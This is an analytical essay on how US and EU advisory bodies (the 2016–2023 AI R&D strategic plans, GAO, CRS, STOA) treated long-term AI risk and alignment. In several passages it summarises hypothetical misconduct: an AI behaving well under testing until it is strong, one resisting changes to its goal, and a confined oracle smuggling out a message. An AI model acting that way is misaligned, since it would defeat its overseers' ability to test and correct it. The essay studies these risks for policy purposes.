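The third reason, which the task force called "goal misspecification", is the simplest form of the alignment problem. It can occur even in a very basic program, and the task force presented it as an ordinary engineering difficulty.

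The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan called for research that would mostly suit ordinary products. It proposed work on systems that can explain their results to a doctor, for example, and on better ways of checking that a system meets both its specification and its users' needs. It also called for defences against attackers who tamper with training data or wear prosthetics to fool facial recognition.

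The strategy ends with a two-sentence passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The task force first says that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that the software makes substantial changes to itself. It then asks for research on four ways of keeping such systems safe.

Self-monitoring architectures would check that a system's behaviour still matched its designers' original goals. Confinement strategies would keep a system from escaping while people evaluated it. Value learning would let a system infer what its users want, so programmers would not have to specify it all. The task force also wanted "value frameworks" that are provably resistant to self-modification, so that a system could rewrite its software without losing the values its designers gave it.

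This list is very specific for a government plan in 2016. It covers both giving a system the right goals and containing it if that fails. The task force took its ideas from the specialist literature. The strategy's references include Amodei's paper, the research priorities that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, and a survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk" by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy.

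In this passage, the task force did not explain what would happen if the research failed, so a reader unfamiliar with the literature could take the research for a remote technical topic. The task force also tied long-term danger to self-modifying software, which Bostrom's argument does not require.

### What the plan could compel, and the money

The plan could not compel anyone to study value learning. The task force stated that the plan did not set research agendas for individual agencies. Agencies could pursue its objectives as far as their missions, legal powers and budgets allowed. The plan also did not regulate the use of AI or bind private companies. Its two formal recommendations were to develop a framework for coordinating research and to study the supply of AI researchers.

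The plan did have some influence on how the government organised AI research. The task force suggested a working group to coordinate this research across agencies, and by 2019 there was one, which also reported government-wide spending on AI research each year. A plan of this kind can also help officials who already want to fund something, because they can cite it as a federal priority in a budget request.

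Government spending on unclassified AI research was rising before the plan appeared, from about $1.1 billion in 2015 to a preliminary $1.2 billion in 2016. These totals cover the whole field and do not separate out spending on safety. Officials mostly worried that the government was spending too little. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of" it.

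The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the first update to the 2016 plan, lists new federal work on safety and security since 2016. The Department of Transportation issued guidance on automated vehicles. In December 2018, the intelligence community's research agency announced two programmes on AI security, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, added one on making AI resistant to deception in February 2019. The Defense Department also committed to leading in "military ethics and AI safety".

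Three of these efforts concern people who attack AI systems, and one concerns cars. The Pentagon's commitment is broader, but the list does not mention value learning, confinement or self-improving systems. It also gives no funding amounts and is not a full account of federal grants, so individual researchers may have received money for work on these topics. But the agencies evidently started with work that fit their security and transport missions. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, likewise notes that agencies invest in areas consistent with their own missions.

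### The updates of 2019 and 2023

The next two administrations kept the plan and revised it. In 2018 the Trump administration asked for comments on it and received nearly 50 responses, none of which called for dropping any of the strategies. Officials kept the 2016 text almost unchanged, put new material in shaded boxes above it, and admitted that some of the old details might be out of date. The Biden administration then rewrote the text. NITRD's page for the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) dates the new version to 23 May 2023, almost six months after the release of ChatGPT.

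| Version | Wording on long-term danger | Research requested for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Systems may become capable of "recursive self-improvement" | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, stable value frameworks |
| 2019 | The same words | The same list |
| 2023 | "Existential risk" from AGI, "through self-modifying AI or other means" | "Additional research", with no list |

In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council kept the 2016 passage word for word and added a new discussion of safety above it. This discussion was more forward-looking than the programmes it introduced. The Council wrote that methods for evaluating and containing AI must keep pace with its capability, and that measuring the safety of "increasingly powerful systems" would need new tests. It also conceded that technical solutions to the known problems "remain elusive". The retention of the 2016 passage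 shows that nobody objected strongly enough to remove it, but not that anybody was working on the subject.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is much franker about long-term risks. Officials wrote that these risks "remain", implying that the government had always acknowledged them, and included existential risk among them. The phrase "or other means" also broadened the earlier narrow focus on self-modification. But the safety strategy no longer included the four research topics. Officials said only that the risks were hard to quantify and needed more study, which gives a programme manager less guidance than the 2016 list did.

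Public comments on the revision had closed well before ChatGPT's release. In March 2022 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2022), an American research group, supported the plan's eight existing aims but proposed changes to seven of them, calling for a "more robust and inclusive approach" to AI ethics and governance. Federal officials added the sentence on existential risk to the final plan in a spring when the subject was on front pages, so they may have been responding more to the news than to seven years of watching milestones.

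The 2019 description of the subcommittee's duties mentioned maintaining the plan and identifying policy issues, but not watching for milestones. In 2023 the National Science and Technology Council returned to the 2016 wording, which described the subcommittee as watching for "the arrival of important technology milestones". The subcommittee may have briefed senior officials privately in the meantime, so the published plans cannot show whether it did this job well.

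In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked for public comments on a new version of the plan. *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, said that the new version should prioritise advances in interpretability, control and robustness. The reason it gave was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. This is close to the 2016 argument that work on present uses also prepares for more dangerous systems.

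### Does present safety work prepare for the long term?

That argument has considerable merit. Amodei and his colleagues had shown that a household robot could exhibit small versions of failures that would be catastrophic in a more powerful system. Researchers can test remedies on existing machines, which they cannot do with a superintelligence. The approach also appeals to people who think the long-term danger is fanciful, since they will want safe cars and reliable medical software anyway.

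When officials updated the plan in 2023, they listed as a long-term risk "specification gaming", in which a system meets a numerical target while avoiding the task. The cleaning robot does this when it switches off its vision. The 2016 policy report had described the same fault as a practical problem for robot builders.

Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* that a weak system might behave well because it cannot yet get away with behaving badly, in which case a long record of good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong. This is a problem for the method that Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, recommended in Pittsburgh, which was to make a long list of possible bad outcomes and test for each of them. Such testing should catch a robot that mops electrical sockets, because the robot does not know that anyone is testing it. It is less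 reassuring for a system that can recognise a test and has a reason to pass.

The claim that the right policies are "almost exactly the same" is harder to defend. It is plausible for research budgets when General AI is decades away, but a government that took loss of control seriously would also want measures that current products do not require, such as rules for containing a system before its developers understand it, or a plan for an emergency in which the system cannot be switched off. The administration's own researchers had asked for work on confinement and on values that survive self-modification, which would do little to improve current products such as spam filters.

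The advice to research longer-term capabilities, which MIRI had welcomed, was easier to neglect than the advice on present risks. Present risks have victims, regulators and companies with products to sell, and the safety programmes that officials listed in 2019 all addressed such risks. If General AI was decades away, a government could safely postpone the specialised work for a few budgets, but if that forecast was wrong, it would need the subcommittee's warning early enough to start the work before the systems arrived.

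## Assessments for the US Congress by GAO and CRS

Congress has two nonpartisan agencies of its own that advise it on technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes briefings for them. Both wrote about AI repeatedly between 2017 and 2022. They distinguished general AI, their usual term for AGI, from the narrow systems already in use, reported that it was probably decades away, and focused on the narrow systems. In 2018 GAO surveyed national security agencies about long-range threats and published a list that included general AI, but did not explain what the agencies feared.

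### What each body may say

The Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, advised Congress alongside GAO and CRS. It studied new technologies at the request of committees, and its staff also examined disasters that had never happened. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) covers several cases, from attacks on single cities to an all-out exchange. A new Republican majority withdrew the office's funding in 1995, and it closed that September.

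GAO took over part of this work in 2002, when it began producing technology assessments alongside its audits. It still works like an auditor, and its quality rules require "sufficient and appropriate evidence" for every assessment. In a typical audit, GAO compares what an agency does with what the law or good practice requires, then recommends changes. Agencies may decline, but they must tell Congress how they have responded. CRS is more restricted. Its analysts set out the issues, the options and the arguments on each side, but make no recommendations.

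These rules favour subjects with a record to examine. Analysts can still write about an uncertain future, but the rules encourage them to report other people's forecasts instead of making their own. Both bodies handled general AI this way.

### The forum of July 2017

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a technology assessment published in March 2018, grew out of a meeting of 21 experts in Washington on 6 and 7 July 2017. GAO largely chose the subject itself. Gene Dodaro, the comptroller general and head of GAO, decided to hold the meeting, and GAO then briefed staff of the House science committee, who wrote a letter requesting the work.

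The National Academy of Sciences drew up a first list of participants, and GAO added names and made the final decisions. To count as an expert, a candidate needed a significant position in the field, relevant publications or a record of speaking about AI. GAO also wanted varied perspectives on economic opportunities, jobs, and privacy and civil rights, but it did not specify long-term safety.

The participants included specialists in policing, patents, self-driving cars and stock-market regulation, but nobody from a research institute like MIRI. The closest was probably Jack Clark of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with the stated aim of building safe AGI. Clark had seven minutes on the second day to speak about "AI in the greater interest of humanity". GAO had promised not to attribute comments to individuals, so readers cannot tell from its account whether Clark raised the dangers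 of AGI.

Five participants declared investments or positions that their advice might affect. GAO let them take part, citing the "overall balance" of the group and its own decision to make no recommendations on AI policy. Because there would be no recommendations, no agency would have to respond to the assessment.

Before the meeting, GAO sent participants profiles of four areas in which AI was already in use or close to it. Tim Persons, GAO's chief scientist, explained in the agency's podcast *Technology Assessment* (2018) that each area involved a different kind of risk.

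| Area | Kind of risk | Example of AI | A question for policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Information | Software that finds and repairs weaknesses in other programs | How to encourage both innovation and security |
| Automated vehicles | Safety of life | A car that can tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag | How to decide that a vehicle is safe enough for the road |
| Criminal justice | Social and constitutional | Forecasts of where crimes will happen and who will reoffend | How to check proprietary algorithms for bias |
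| Financial services | Financial | Automated investment advice and fraud detection | How to protect personal data and keep lending fair |

The narrow choice of subjects produced some practical advice. One participant argued that regulators should compare AI with current practice rather than perfection, or "we get nowhere". This comparison makes sense for cars, since the Department of Transportation linked 94 per cent of crashes to a human choice or error. It does not help with a system that might escape human control, because there is no human performance to compare it with.

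### Three waves of AI

GAO described the technology's progress in three waves, a scheme John Launchbury had presented at DARPA in 2016. In the first wave, experts write rules for a computer to follow, as in tax software. In the second, programs find statistical patterns in data, which lets them recognise speech or steer a car, though with "minimal reasoning capabilities". Third-wave systems would combine the strengths of the first two, cope with unfamiliar situations and explain their decisions. GAO gave the example of a ship that could navigate by itself for months, and said this wave was only just beginning.

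Large language models acquired much of the third wave's flexibility through the second wave's statistical methods, but they still cannot reliably explain what they do. The scheme implies that AI will become easier to understand as it becomes more capable, so a member of Congress who relied on it would have expected opacity to become less of a problem when it was becoming more serious.

### General AI in the 2018 assessment

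GAO defined general AI as any system at least as intelligent as a person in all the situations that people deal with. Like the National Intelligence Council's later definition, this covers both AGI and superintelligence. GAO gave two fictional examples, the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Lieutenant Commander Data from *Star Trek*. HAL kills most of its crew, while Data is a loyal officer. GAO did not discuss this difference, which illustrates what is at stake in value alignment.

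GAO also reported that "some observers believe that general AI is unlikely to be achieved for decades". It did not name these observers or give any competing estimate, although the White House had cited a range of estimates in 2016. GAO said it was important "in the interim" to consider policies for the AI that was coming into use. It repeated the forecast a few pages later and did not discuss what general AI might do if it arrived.

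A few other passages come close to the subject:

- One participant wondered whether AI might become competent enough to manipulate people, especially those with dementia or others who depend on it.
- Another said that designers would have to build systems for surroundings in which nobody could anticipate everything that might go wrong. The proposed answer was "computational ethics", which would let a machine choose options that reflect agreed values.
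- GAO noted that technologists had begun to write their own ethical rules, and gave the Asilomar AI Principles, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI as examples. Some participants doubted the value of rules that bind nobody.

The second of these describes part of the alignment problem, and GAO listed computational ethics among the areas that needed more research. The third is a missed opportunity, because GAO mentioned the Asilomar principles only as an example of self-regulation, citing a paper about the use of AI in public services. The principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks and for strict control of AI that improves itself.

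Persons was more dismissive in the podcast, where his main message was "be not afraid". He said that he enjoyed science-fiction films, "but that's not the reality", and that people should be "concerned but not overly concerned". He also said that important decisions need wisdom and knowledge "beyond what a machine can or will have". This went further than the assessment, which had only put general AI decades away. In his June 2018 testimony to two House subcommittees, *Artificial Intelligence*, Persons (2018) returned to the official wording and said that GAO's work helped to clarify the technology's "near-term future".

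### The 2018 survey of long-range threats

GAO's other 2018 study, *National Security*, published in December, covered the more distant future. A House committee, in its report on the annual defence bill, had told GAO to identify emerging threats with serious consequences for national security. Auditors sent a questionnaire to 45 organisations in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), asking about threats that might appear in roughly five years or more, or at an unknown time.

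After GAO excluded organisations that did not do this kind of work, 28 of the remaining 36 completed the questionnaire. GAO left two of the 28 out of its analysis because they replied more than three months late. One was DARPA, which was funding much of the government's advanced AI research. ODNI listed no threats on its form and instead referred GAO to the 2017 edition of Global Trends, which described AI mainly as a danger to jobs.

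The organisations named about 210 threats. Two analysts sorted them independently and a third settled disagreements, which produced 26 broader threats in four categories. AI came under "dual-use technologies", together with quantum computing and biotechnology. GAO described the threat in one sentence, saying that adversaries could get hold of AI through affordable commercial designs and use it in areas such as weapons. It also mentioned AI in connection with propaganda, worldwide surveillance and the hunt for American submarines. All of these are forms of misuse or military competition.

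Beside the description of AI, however, GAO listed two examples of the threat: the development of AI by states and other groups, and "Intelligent Systems with General AI". The public version does not explain the latter term. GAO had issued a classified version in September with a full profile of each threat, including its effects and questions for oversight, so members of Congress with access may have learned more.

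GAO's categories left little room for an American accident, such as a company in California losing control of its own AI system. GAO defined a threat as an actor with the capability and intent to do harm, or an event that could do harm. It described dual-use technologies as dangerous "in an adversary's hands", and its category for events without an adversary included only disease, climate change and migration.

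GAO's survey shows that general AI had reached a federal list of long-range threats four years before ChatGPT. Pandemic disease was on the same list, a year before COVID-19 appeared. It is harder to establish what happened next, because GAO did not examine whether any agency was addressing the threats, and the public version contains no recommendations.

### What the 2021 framework audits

In the next few years GAO moved from describing AI to working out how to inspect it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it published in June of that year, is a framework of 31 practices for agencies that use AI, with questions for auditors to ask and evidence for them to collect. A practice qualified if at least two independent sources had called it important. The practices fall under four headings:

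- **Governance:** set clear goals, assign responsibility and plan for risks.
- **Data:** record where the data came from and check them for errors and bias.
- **Performance:** define measures of success, test against them and arrange human supervision.
- **Monitoring:** watch for changes after release, and decide whether the system is still useful or ready for wider use.

One of GAO's examples was a program that American health-care providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the people with the greatest needs, but they had it predict health-care spending. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the program underestimated their risk. An auditor could catch this by asking why the developers chose spending as a measure and by comparing results across groups. GAO presented this as a case of bias, but it is also an example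 of the "goal misspecification" that federal researchers had described in 2016.

GAO limited the framework to "current AI technology". None of its practices is devoted to testing for dangerous abilities, containing a system during development, or detecting one that behaves well only under observation. GAO calls for human supervision but assumes that supervisors can intervene. In the life cycle it took from the OECD, an operator can decide to retire a system at any point during its use. That assumption fails if people lose control of the system. GAO promised on its blog that the framework would help to ensure that "humans run the system—not the other way around", which is an ambitious claim for a guide to documentation and testing.

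Congress had made a similar assumption in a law that took effect in January 2021, which defined AI as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". This is a reasonable description of what developers intend, but people concerned about loss of control worry about systems that pursue other objectives. GAO used a broader description of AI, though it did not give this concern as the reason.

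The framework is guidance, and GAO has no general power to audit private AI laboratories, where the most advanced systems were being built. A GAO employee emailed the National Institute of Standards and Technology about the framework while the institute was preparing its own guide to AI risks (Mayo 2021, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework*). GAO's auditors later used the framework to examine AI at the Department of Homeland Security. GAO's emphasis stayed the same after ChatGPT's release. In testimony to a Senate committee in May 2023, its chief data scientist concentrated on independent audits and the shortage of federal staff with digital skills (Ariga 2023).

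### How CRS bounded the subject

CRS published a two-page *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* in 2017 and a much longer report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, in April 2018. In the longer report, Daniel Hoadley and Nathan Lucas wrote that all existing AI systems were narrow and that experts generally expected general AI to be many decades away. They then discussed military uses of narrow AI, including intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and autonomous weapons, and competition with China and Russia. CRS updated the report several times up to 2020 and kept this structure.

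The CRS report describes a more limited form of losing control. CRS warned that combat at machine speed could outpace people's ability to manage events, so that a system out of control might do more damage. It also noted that people usually make mistakes one at a time, whereas many copies of an AI system could fail simultaneously and in the same way. Neither danger requires general intelligence. Both are ordinary kinds of accident, but they could be large enough to start or widen a war, and CRS took them more seriously than GAO took any of the long-term risks it wrote about.

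In *Emerging Military Technologies*, which it first issued in 2020 and was still updating in 2022, CRS said that general AI did not exist and might never exist. Its broad survey, *Artificial Intelligence: Background, Selected Issues, and Policy Considerations* (2021), dealt mainly with research funding, jobs, international competition, standards and ethics, which were the subjects of bills that members were considering. Because CRS exists to help Congress legislate, it could easily mention a danger only in the definitions section if no bill addressed it.

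### In defence of the near term

GAO and CRS had good reasons to concentrate on existing systems. Auditors can examine only systems that exist. In 2016, for example, GAO found that the FBI had done only limited testing of its face-recognition system, and recommended that the bureau check the system's accuracy and protect privacy better. GAO had evidence, an agency responsible for the problem and a remedy. A warning about superintelligence in 2018 would have lacked all three, and most experts would have considered it premature.

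GAO and CRS also depend on the trust of two parties that agree on little. Critics had accused the Office of Technology Assessment of bias, and its closure showed that Congress can shut down advisers it no longer values. Some near-term work would also be useful later, as the White House had argued in 2016, because any serious attempt to control AGI would need clear goals, independent tests and named people in charge.

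This defence is stronger for the 2021 framework than for the 2018 assessment, because an audit manual has to deal with things auditors can inspect, while a technology assessment is supposed to look ahead. The old office's study of nuclear war shows that careful analysts could describe to Congress an unprecedented catastrophe without claiming to predict it. GAO could have set out the main forecasts for general AI, the reasons for disagreement and the signs that would point to an earlier date, without making a recommendation or taking a view on who was right.

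The omission was not entirely Congress's fault. Congress did not order a general assessment of catastrophic risks until the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, which gave the task to the executive branch. But GAO had chosen the subject of its 2017 forum itself, and its 2018 survey showed that it could collect opinions about distant threats under its existing rules.

### Advanced AI since 2025

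In *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), GAO listed five risks to people: unsafe systems, poor accountability, loss of privacy, weak cybersecurity and unintentional bias. It said that firm conclusions were difficult because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose important technical information. White House officials had warned of such secrecy in 2016. In September 2025, GAO published a short briefing on AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

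The CRS report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares American policy with approaches abroad and sets out the options for Congress. One of those approaches is the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of their "systemic risk". CRS can therefore now discuss catastrophic risk with Congress by comparing laws, without making a forecast of its own.

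## The European Parliament's technology assessments and the 2018 study on fearing AI

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) get their technology assessments from STOA. In March 2018 STOA published a full argument for taking superintelligence seriously, which neither GAO nor CRS had given Congress, and an equally full argument that the danger was a fantasy. STOA's staff wrote two papers, in 2019 and 2020, that distinguished superintelligence scenarios from the AI already in use. The policy options that followed had no separate heading for these scenarios.

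### How STOA works

The MEPs on the panel choose the subjects. Officials in the Scientific Foresight Unit, part of the Parliament's research service, organise the work and either write the reports themselves or bring in outside experts. Under a standard disclaimer, the authors are solely responsible for the content, and their opinions should not be taken as the Parliament's official position. Even an official position has limited force, because the Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws and can only ask the European Commission to do so.

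In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots, the Parliament had already noted that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. In a 2016 draft, Mady Delvaux, the MEP in charge of the text, had written that this could happen within a few decades and warned that it could threaten people's control over their own creation, and even the survival of the species. The final version left out the estimate of a few decades and the warning.

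### The workshop of October 2017

María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal MEP, asked STOA for an event on whether people could be optimistic about AI. The event took place in Brussels on 19 October 2017. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) advertised an opening lecture on "rational optimism" by Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist. *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) reports that Pinker used several long-term measures of human wellbeing to argue that there is every reason to be optimistic about the future in general. Four panellists then gave their views on whether this optimism applied to AI.

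Past progress is weak evidence on that question, since none of it happened alongside machines more capable than people. One panellist, the statistician Olle Häggström of Chalmers University in Sweden, also objected to the framing. In a later blog post, *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great* (Häggström, 2024), he recalled having treated both optimism and pessimism as "biased distortions of the evidence at hand". He was willing to call optimism rational only if it meant a well-calibrated view of the future combined with the working assumption that present actions can improve it.

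The panellists developed their talks into essays, and STOA let them argue in their own terms. Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018) reached very different conclusions from one another in *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, the Spanish edition. In the foreword, Giménez Barbat leaned towards the sceptics. She warned politicians against legislating on problems that do not exist, and cited the idea that a superintelligence would inevitably turn against humanity as an exaggerated fear. Pinker endorsed the collection. Boucher (2018) quotes him in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* as saying that many hopes and fears about AI were "barely grounded in reality".

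### Bentley's case against the fears

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, complained that the people who build AI rarely get a hearing in debates about it. He based his case on three "laws":

- **Challenges produce intelligence.** A police system that reads number plates would not become cleverer even if it could modify itself, because nothing would require it to.
- **Intelligence needs the right structure.** More computing power is not enough, and engineers must design new algorithms for new kinds of problem.
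- **Intelligence needs exhaustive testing.** Any change to a system may damage abilities it already has, so engineers must test everything again.

The third law is the most persuasive. Bentley imagined a system that sorts objects by colour and recognises ten colours, so it has to handle at most ten kinds of object. If it used a hundred features, each with ten possible values, it would have to handle 10<sup>100</sup> combinations, too many for anyone to test. Mathematics cannot predict how a new general intelligence would behave either. Bentley concluded that testing would increasingly slow progress as systems became more capable.

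However, this shows only that a reliable general system would be hard to build. A company could still release a capable one after testing it in a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet, which is what people who fear loss of control are worried about. Bentley quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who found it hard to see why anyone would install such systems on a large scale without a lot of testing, but competition between companies is one reason they might.

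For the second law, Bentley relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no algorithm outperforms all others on every possible problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to problems with no pattern, whereas the problems people want to solve have much in common. Häggström replied that the human brain already runs software that can solve an open-ended range of problems. Bentley's answer, that the brain uses different structures for different tasks, is fair, but one brain can still learn both to drive and to manage investments.

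Later evidence also counts against Bentley here. Häggström pointed out in a 2021 blog post, *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, that OpenAI had used no new methods to improve on GPT-2 when it built GPT-3, but had just made the model much bigger. Bentley's first law explains how intelligence grows but does not set a limit, since developers can keep supplying harder challenges.

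Bentley's policy advice does not depend on any of the laws. He wanted safety rules and certification for each critical use of AI, including road tests for driverless cars, new driving tests for their owners and signals to show pedestrians that a car has detected them. He feared that scare stories would distract officials from this work and cause deaths. He also expected exaggerated claims to lead to heavy regulation and then a collapse in funding, as earlier hype about AI had done.

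### Häggström on superintelligence

Häggström discussed unemployment and autonomous weapons, but most of his essay was about superintelligence. He considered separately whether such a system would ever exist and what it would do. At the workshop, Bentley had disputed the first point and Pinker the second.

On the first, Häggström argued that the human brain is unlikely to be the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter, since it is a product of evolution. If a better arrangement exists, a computer can in principle simulate it, though he did not claim to know how hard it would be to find. Among the 100 most-cited researchers in the Müller and Bostrom survey, which the White House had also used, the median estimate for human-level AI was 2050, but answers ranged across the whole century and beyond. Häggström concluded that superintelligence might arrive within decades, in centuries or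 never, and warned against assuming that an uncertain date must be a distant one.

On the second, he drew on work by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They argue that a system can have almost any goal, however intelligent it is, and that very different goals give it reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources, improve its own software and keep its goal unchanged, because these help it achieve more. Bostrom had also warned that a system whose goal conflicts with human values has a reason to behave well until it is strong.

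Häggström's example was an AI that runs a paperclip factory, becomes superintelligent and considers whether to switch its goal to protecting ecosystems. It has to judge the change by its current goal, so it chooses whichever option leads to more paperclips. It therefore keeps that goal and will probably resist anyone who tries to alter it. For this reason, he thought researchers must solve alignment before such a system exists, which may take all the time available even if superintelligence is decades away.

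At the workshop, Pinker answered, "don't build such stupid systems!" This is sensible advice, but designers can follow it only if they can tell in advance which systems are stupid. Pinker had also said that an AI would fight for survival if people gave it that goal. Häggström replied that nobody has to give it that goal, because surviving helps an AI achieve nearly any other goal.

Pinker also argued that the public already has nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more global threat might make people give up on the future. Häggström accepted that the argument might have some merit, but thought it a poor reason to keep quiet about a danger that could kill everyone.

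Häggström called the theory plausible but open to revision, unlike a mathematical theorem. It describes a machine that plans ahead in pursuit of a stable goal, and not every AI system works like that. In the essay, he was more pessimistic about confining a superintelligence than in another paper from the same months. Häggström (2017), in *Three papers on AI futurology*, summarises that paper, which considers an AI that can only answer yes or no and is reset after every answer. He thought such an AI might in principle be able to smuggle out a dangerous message, but that it was unclear whether it could do so in practice.

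He gave no probability for a catastrophe and no budget for preventing one, which is the larger gap for a legislator. His argument justifies some alignment research, but it doesn't show how much, or what else governments should do.

### Brundage's conditions and Metzinger's charter

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, was optimistic about AI on certain conditions. In the English version of his essay, *Scaling Up Humanity*, he wrote that there had been "little systematic discussion" of how AI might be beneficial in the long term. He set out to fill that gap and said he was not making a prediction.

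People would first have to make sure that AI systems do what they want and do not resist human control. They would also have to prevent an excessive concentration of power and wealth, and avoid a race in which developers neglect safety. Brundage then assumed that they had managed all this and described three benefits:

- AI could speed up almost any task, including scientific research.
- It could help rivals to cooperate, for example by checking that states are keeping to an arms-control agreement. Encryption might allow it to do this without any person seeing the private data.
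- It could let people live well without having to work.

The essay is a useful reminder that delaying AI also has downsides. But Brundage's optimism is conditional, and he did not estimate how likely people are to meet his conditions, so his argument is compatible with a high risk of disaster. He cited Bostrom on the control problem and acknowledged that humanity might not survive to enjoy AI's benefits.

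Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, wanted to discuss managing risk instead of optimism and pessimism. He made 15 recommendations, far more than the other three authors. He said the EU should draw up a European charter on AI immediately and begin work on a global one, since companies could otherwise move risky research to countries with lax rules. He wanted the EU to ban research on its territory into offensive autonomous weapons. He also called for a ban on research that might create artificial consciousness, because copying such systems could produce suffering on an enormous scale. His other recommendations covered basic income, a code of conduct for researchers and faster rule-making.

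Metzinger also considered loss of control, but less directly. He asked, without answering, when it would be rational to abandon research that might lead to rapidly self-improving systems without reliable human values, and pointed out that influenza researchers had once voluntarily paused dangerous experiments. Although the charter would set binding safety standards for AI research in general, Metzinger did not propose a specific ban on creating uncontrollable machines, as he did for conscious ones.

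The main difficulty with his plan, as he recognized, is that a European ban might only push research abroad, and he thought current incentives made global cooperation very unlikely. To justify trying anyway, he quoted a principle from an earlier policy paper that expensive precautions can be worthwhile against an unlikely risk if the stakes are high enough.

### Where the four disagreed

| Author | Expectation of superintelligence | Main method | Advice |
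|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley | None; it is fiction | Experience of building AI, supported by theorems | Certify each safety-critical product |
| Brundage | AI able to do any human task is likely eventually, at an unknown date | A scenario that assumes success | Meet the conditions, but do not avoid AI |
| Häggström | Possible within decades, but also in centuries or never | Surveys and reasoning about goals | Start alignment research now |
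| Metzinger | No forecast | Risk management under uncertainty | A charter, bans and faster rule-making |

Bentley and Häggström disagreed about whether engineers can find an algorithm with general problem-solving ability, a factual question that further research could settle. They were also far apart on probability. Bentley mentioned a survey that gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. He dismissed it by recalling that in 1961 Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computing, had wrongly expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 to 15 years. Shannon's mistake is a reason to distrust predicted dates, but it does not justify certainty that AI will never outperform people at every task.

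The disagreement about method mattered most for policy. Bentley wanted evidence of a danger before governments acted on it. Metzinger and Häggström thought expert disagreement was itself a reason to prepare. Boucher and Lawrie concluded that a rational position would be more nuanced than "unbridled optimism or crippling fear". That is hard to dispute, but it does not help an MEP choose between the two approaches. STOA could have asked the panellists what evidence would change their minds, and then watched for it.

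### Present and speculative AI

Philip Boucher, the STOA official who managed the collection, put "current" and "speculative" challenges under separate headings in *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019), a briefing for MEPs. He did so because the term "AI" covers both cancer diagnosis and self-replicating robots, and he wanted people to tie their arguments to particular methods, timeframes and probabilities.

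The current challenges included bias, privacy, opaque decisions and excessive trust in automation. The speculative ones he described included an AI that hides its abilities until it is too powerful to control, and another that turns all matter on Earth into paperclips. He was equally sceptical about the utopias that companies promise, which he called "an unrealistic marketing story". He accepted that even a very unlikely outcome can be serious enough to deserve "at least some reflection", but he mainly valued the scenarios as a way to think about milder problems, such as changing patterns of work.

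The boundary between the two categories was not always clear. Boucher discussed fully autonomous weapons under the speculative heading, as a possible "red line", but said they were "certainly within the capabilities of today's AI". The other red line was artificial consciousness, which was Metzinger's concern. The briefing links to the 2018 collection on the same page.

Boucher kept the division in a much longer study, *Artificial intelligence* (2020). He explained AGI, superintelligence and several possible routes to them, including simulated evolution and copying a human brain. He wrote that AGI would need at least one "paradigm shift" and would probably remain speculative for many years. The chapter on effects has about eleven pages on current challenges and three on speculative ones.

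The study then offers more than 100 possible measures, grouped into 21 themes. The seven themes for regulation and economic policy include competition, transparency, liability and resilience against "a range of problematic outcomes". Resilience could cover a loss of control, but none of the seven is specifically about it. In the summary, Boucher lists AI escaping human control, along with artificial emotions and consciousness, as matters that raise "interesting – yet speculative – philosophical questions", which give a parliamentary committee less to act on than a subject like liability.

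Häggström had argued that alignment research might take decades and should therefore start now, even if superintelligence was not a present concern. That practical point was lost in the process. Boucher recognised that preparing for future AI and managing existing AI were related, but organised the proposed measures mainly around existing AI.

One of Boucher's footnotes gives a reason to be cautious about the timing. In 2014 Bostrom suggested that a computer might beat the world champion at Go within ten years, and one did so within three. Boucher also described predictive text as fairly simple, linking each word to those that commonly follow it. He finished the study in June 2020, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which showed how much a system trained to predict the next word could do.

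### Uptake in the Parliament

Most of the visible uptake of the 2018 collection was in publications connected to STOA, such as Boucher's briefing. *Towards a democratically upgraded Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the European Science-Media Hub, which STOA oversees, lists the collection among its useful links. Metzinger pursued his proposals further, joining the Commission's expert group on AI in 2018 and later publishing an expanded version of his essay as *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*.

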